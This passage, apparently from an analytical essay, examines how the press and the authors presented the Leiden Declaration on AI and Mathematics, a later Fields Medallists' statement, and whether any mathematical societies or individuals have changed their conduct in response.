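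Harris criticizes much of the coverage in a newsletter post, *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*, complaining that reporters kept using words like "fear" and "anxiety". *Science* called the Declaration a "public cry for help". The Swedish newspaper Dagens ETC ran its story under a headline about AI panic and suggested that signatories might be nervous because AI tools had recently solved problems that the signatories could not. Readers of such a story would be more likely to learn what mathematicians stood to lose than that the authors also worried about harm to people outside the profession.

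The authors' own publicity for the declaration put little emphasis on war and surveillance. The launch press release, which the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications also carried, lists five threats to mathematics before mentioning either. It quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz on protecting proof, attribution and insight. When Karthik Ganapathy, one of the sixteen authors, asked colleagues on a mailing list to sign, he described the text as setting out shared concern about AI in mathematical research. The declaration had about 1,500 signatures at the time (Ganapathy, *Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics*). Thousands of people signed later, and anyone who came to the text through a message like his had little reason to think of it as a statement about war.

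It is also unclear how strongly the drafters felt about these passages. Rodrigo Ochigame told Gizmodo that the group had reached full consensus, but told Leiden University (2026) that it had reached consensus "on the main points". If the second description is more accurate, a drafter could have accepted the sentences on warfare without much enthusiasm.

### The Fields Medallists' statement

A second joint statement appeared on 11 September 2026. Tao (2026) announced that he and 24 other Fields Medallists had made a declaration on mathematics and AI. Like the Leiden group, he invited others to sign. He linked to an article in The Economist about leading mathematicians' outrage at OpenAI's methods.

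The announcement doesn't mention war or surveillance, though the statement itself may. The subject of The Economist's coverage suggests that the immediate quarrel was over how a company had treated mathematicians. Some people joined the Leiden list for similar reasons that autumn. Marcus Waurick, a mathematician in Freiberg, wrote that the argument over the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, had shown how badly the Declaration was needed. He cited the entanglement of research, personal interests, resources and commercial motives.

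### Changes in conduct

None of the four endorsements or 184 comments mentions a society that has adopted rules on harmful work, or a mathematician who has left a project because of the Declaration. This is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because a society would normally publish new rules in its minutes or code of conduct, and changing the rules can take more than six months.

The comments mention one organised response, a university union branch motion on "Resisting AI" that Troy Astarte, a senior lecturer at Swansea University, reports writing. Astarte does not say whether the motion covers military work. A union is a plausible place for such a motion because it can defend a member who refuses an assignment, which most mathematical societies cannot do.

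Individual withdrawals would be even harder to find, because the Declaration, unlike the Uppsala Code, does not call on people to make their judgments public. A mathematician could follow its advice fully without others in the profession knowing.
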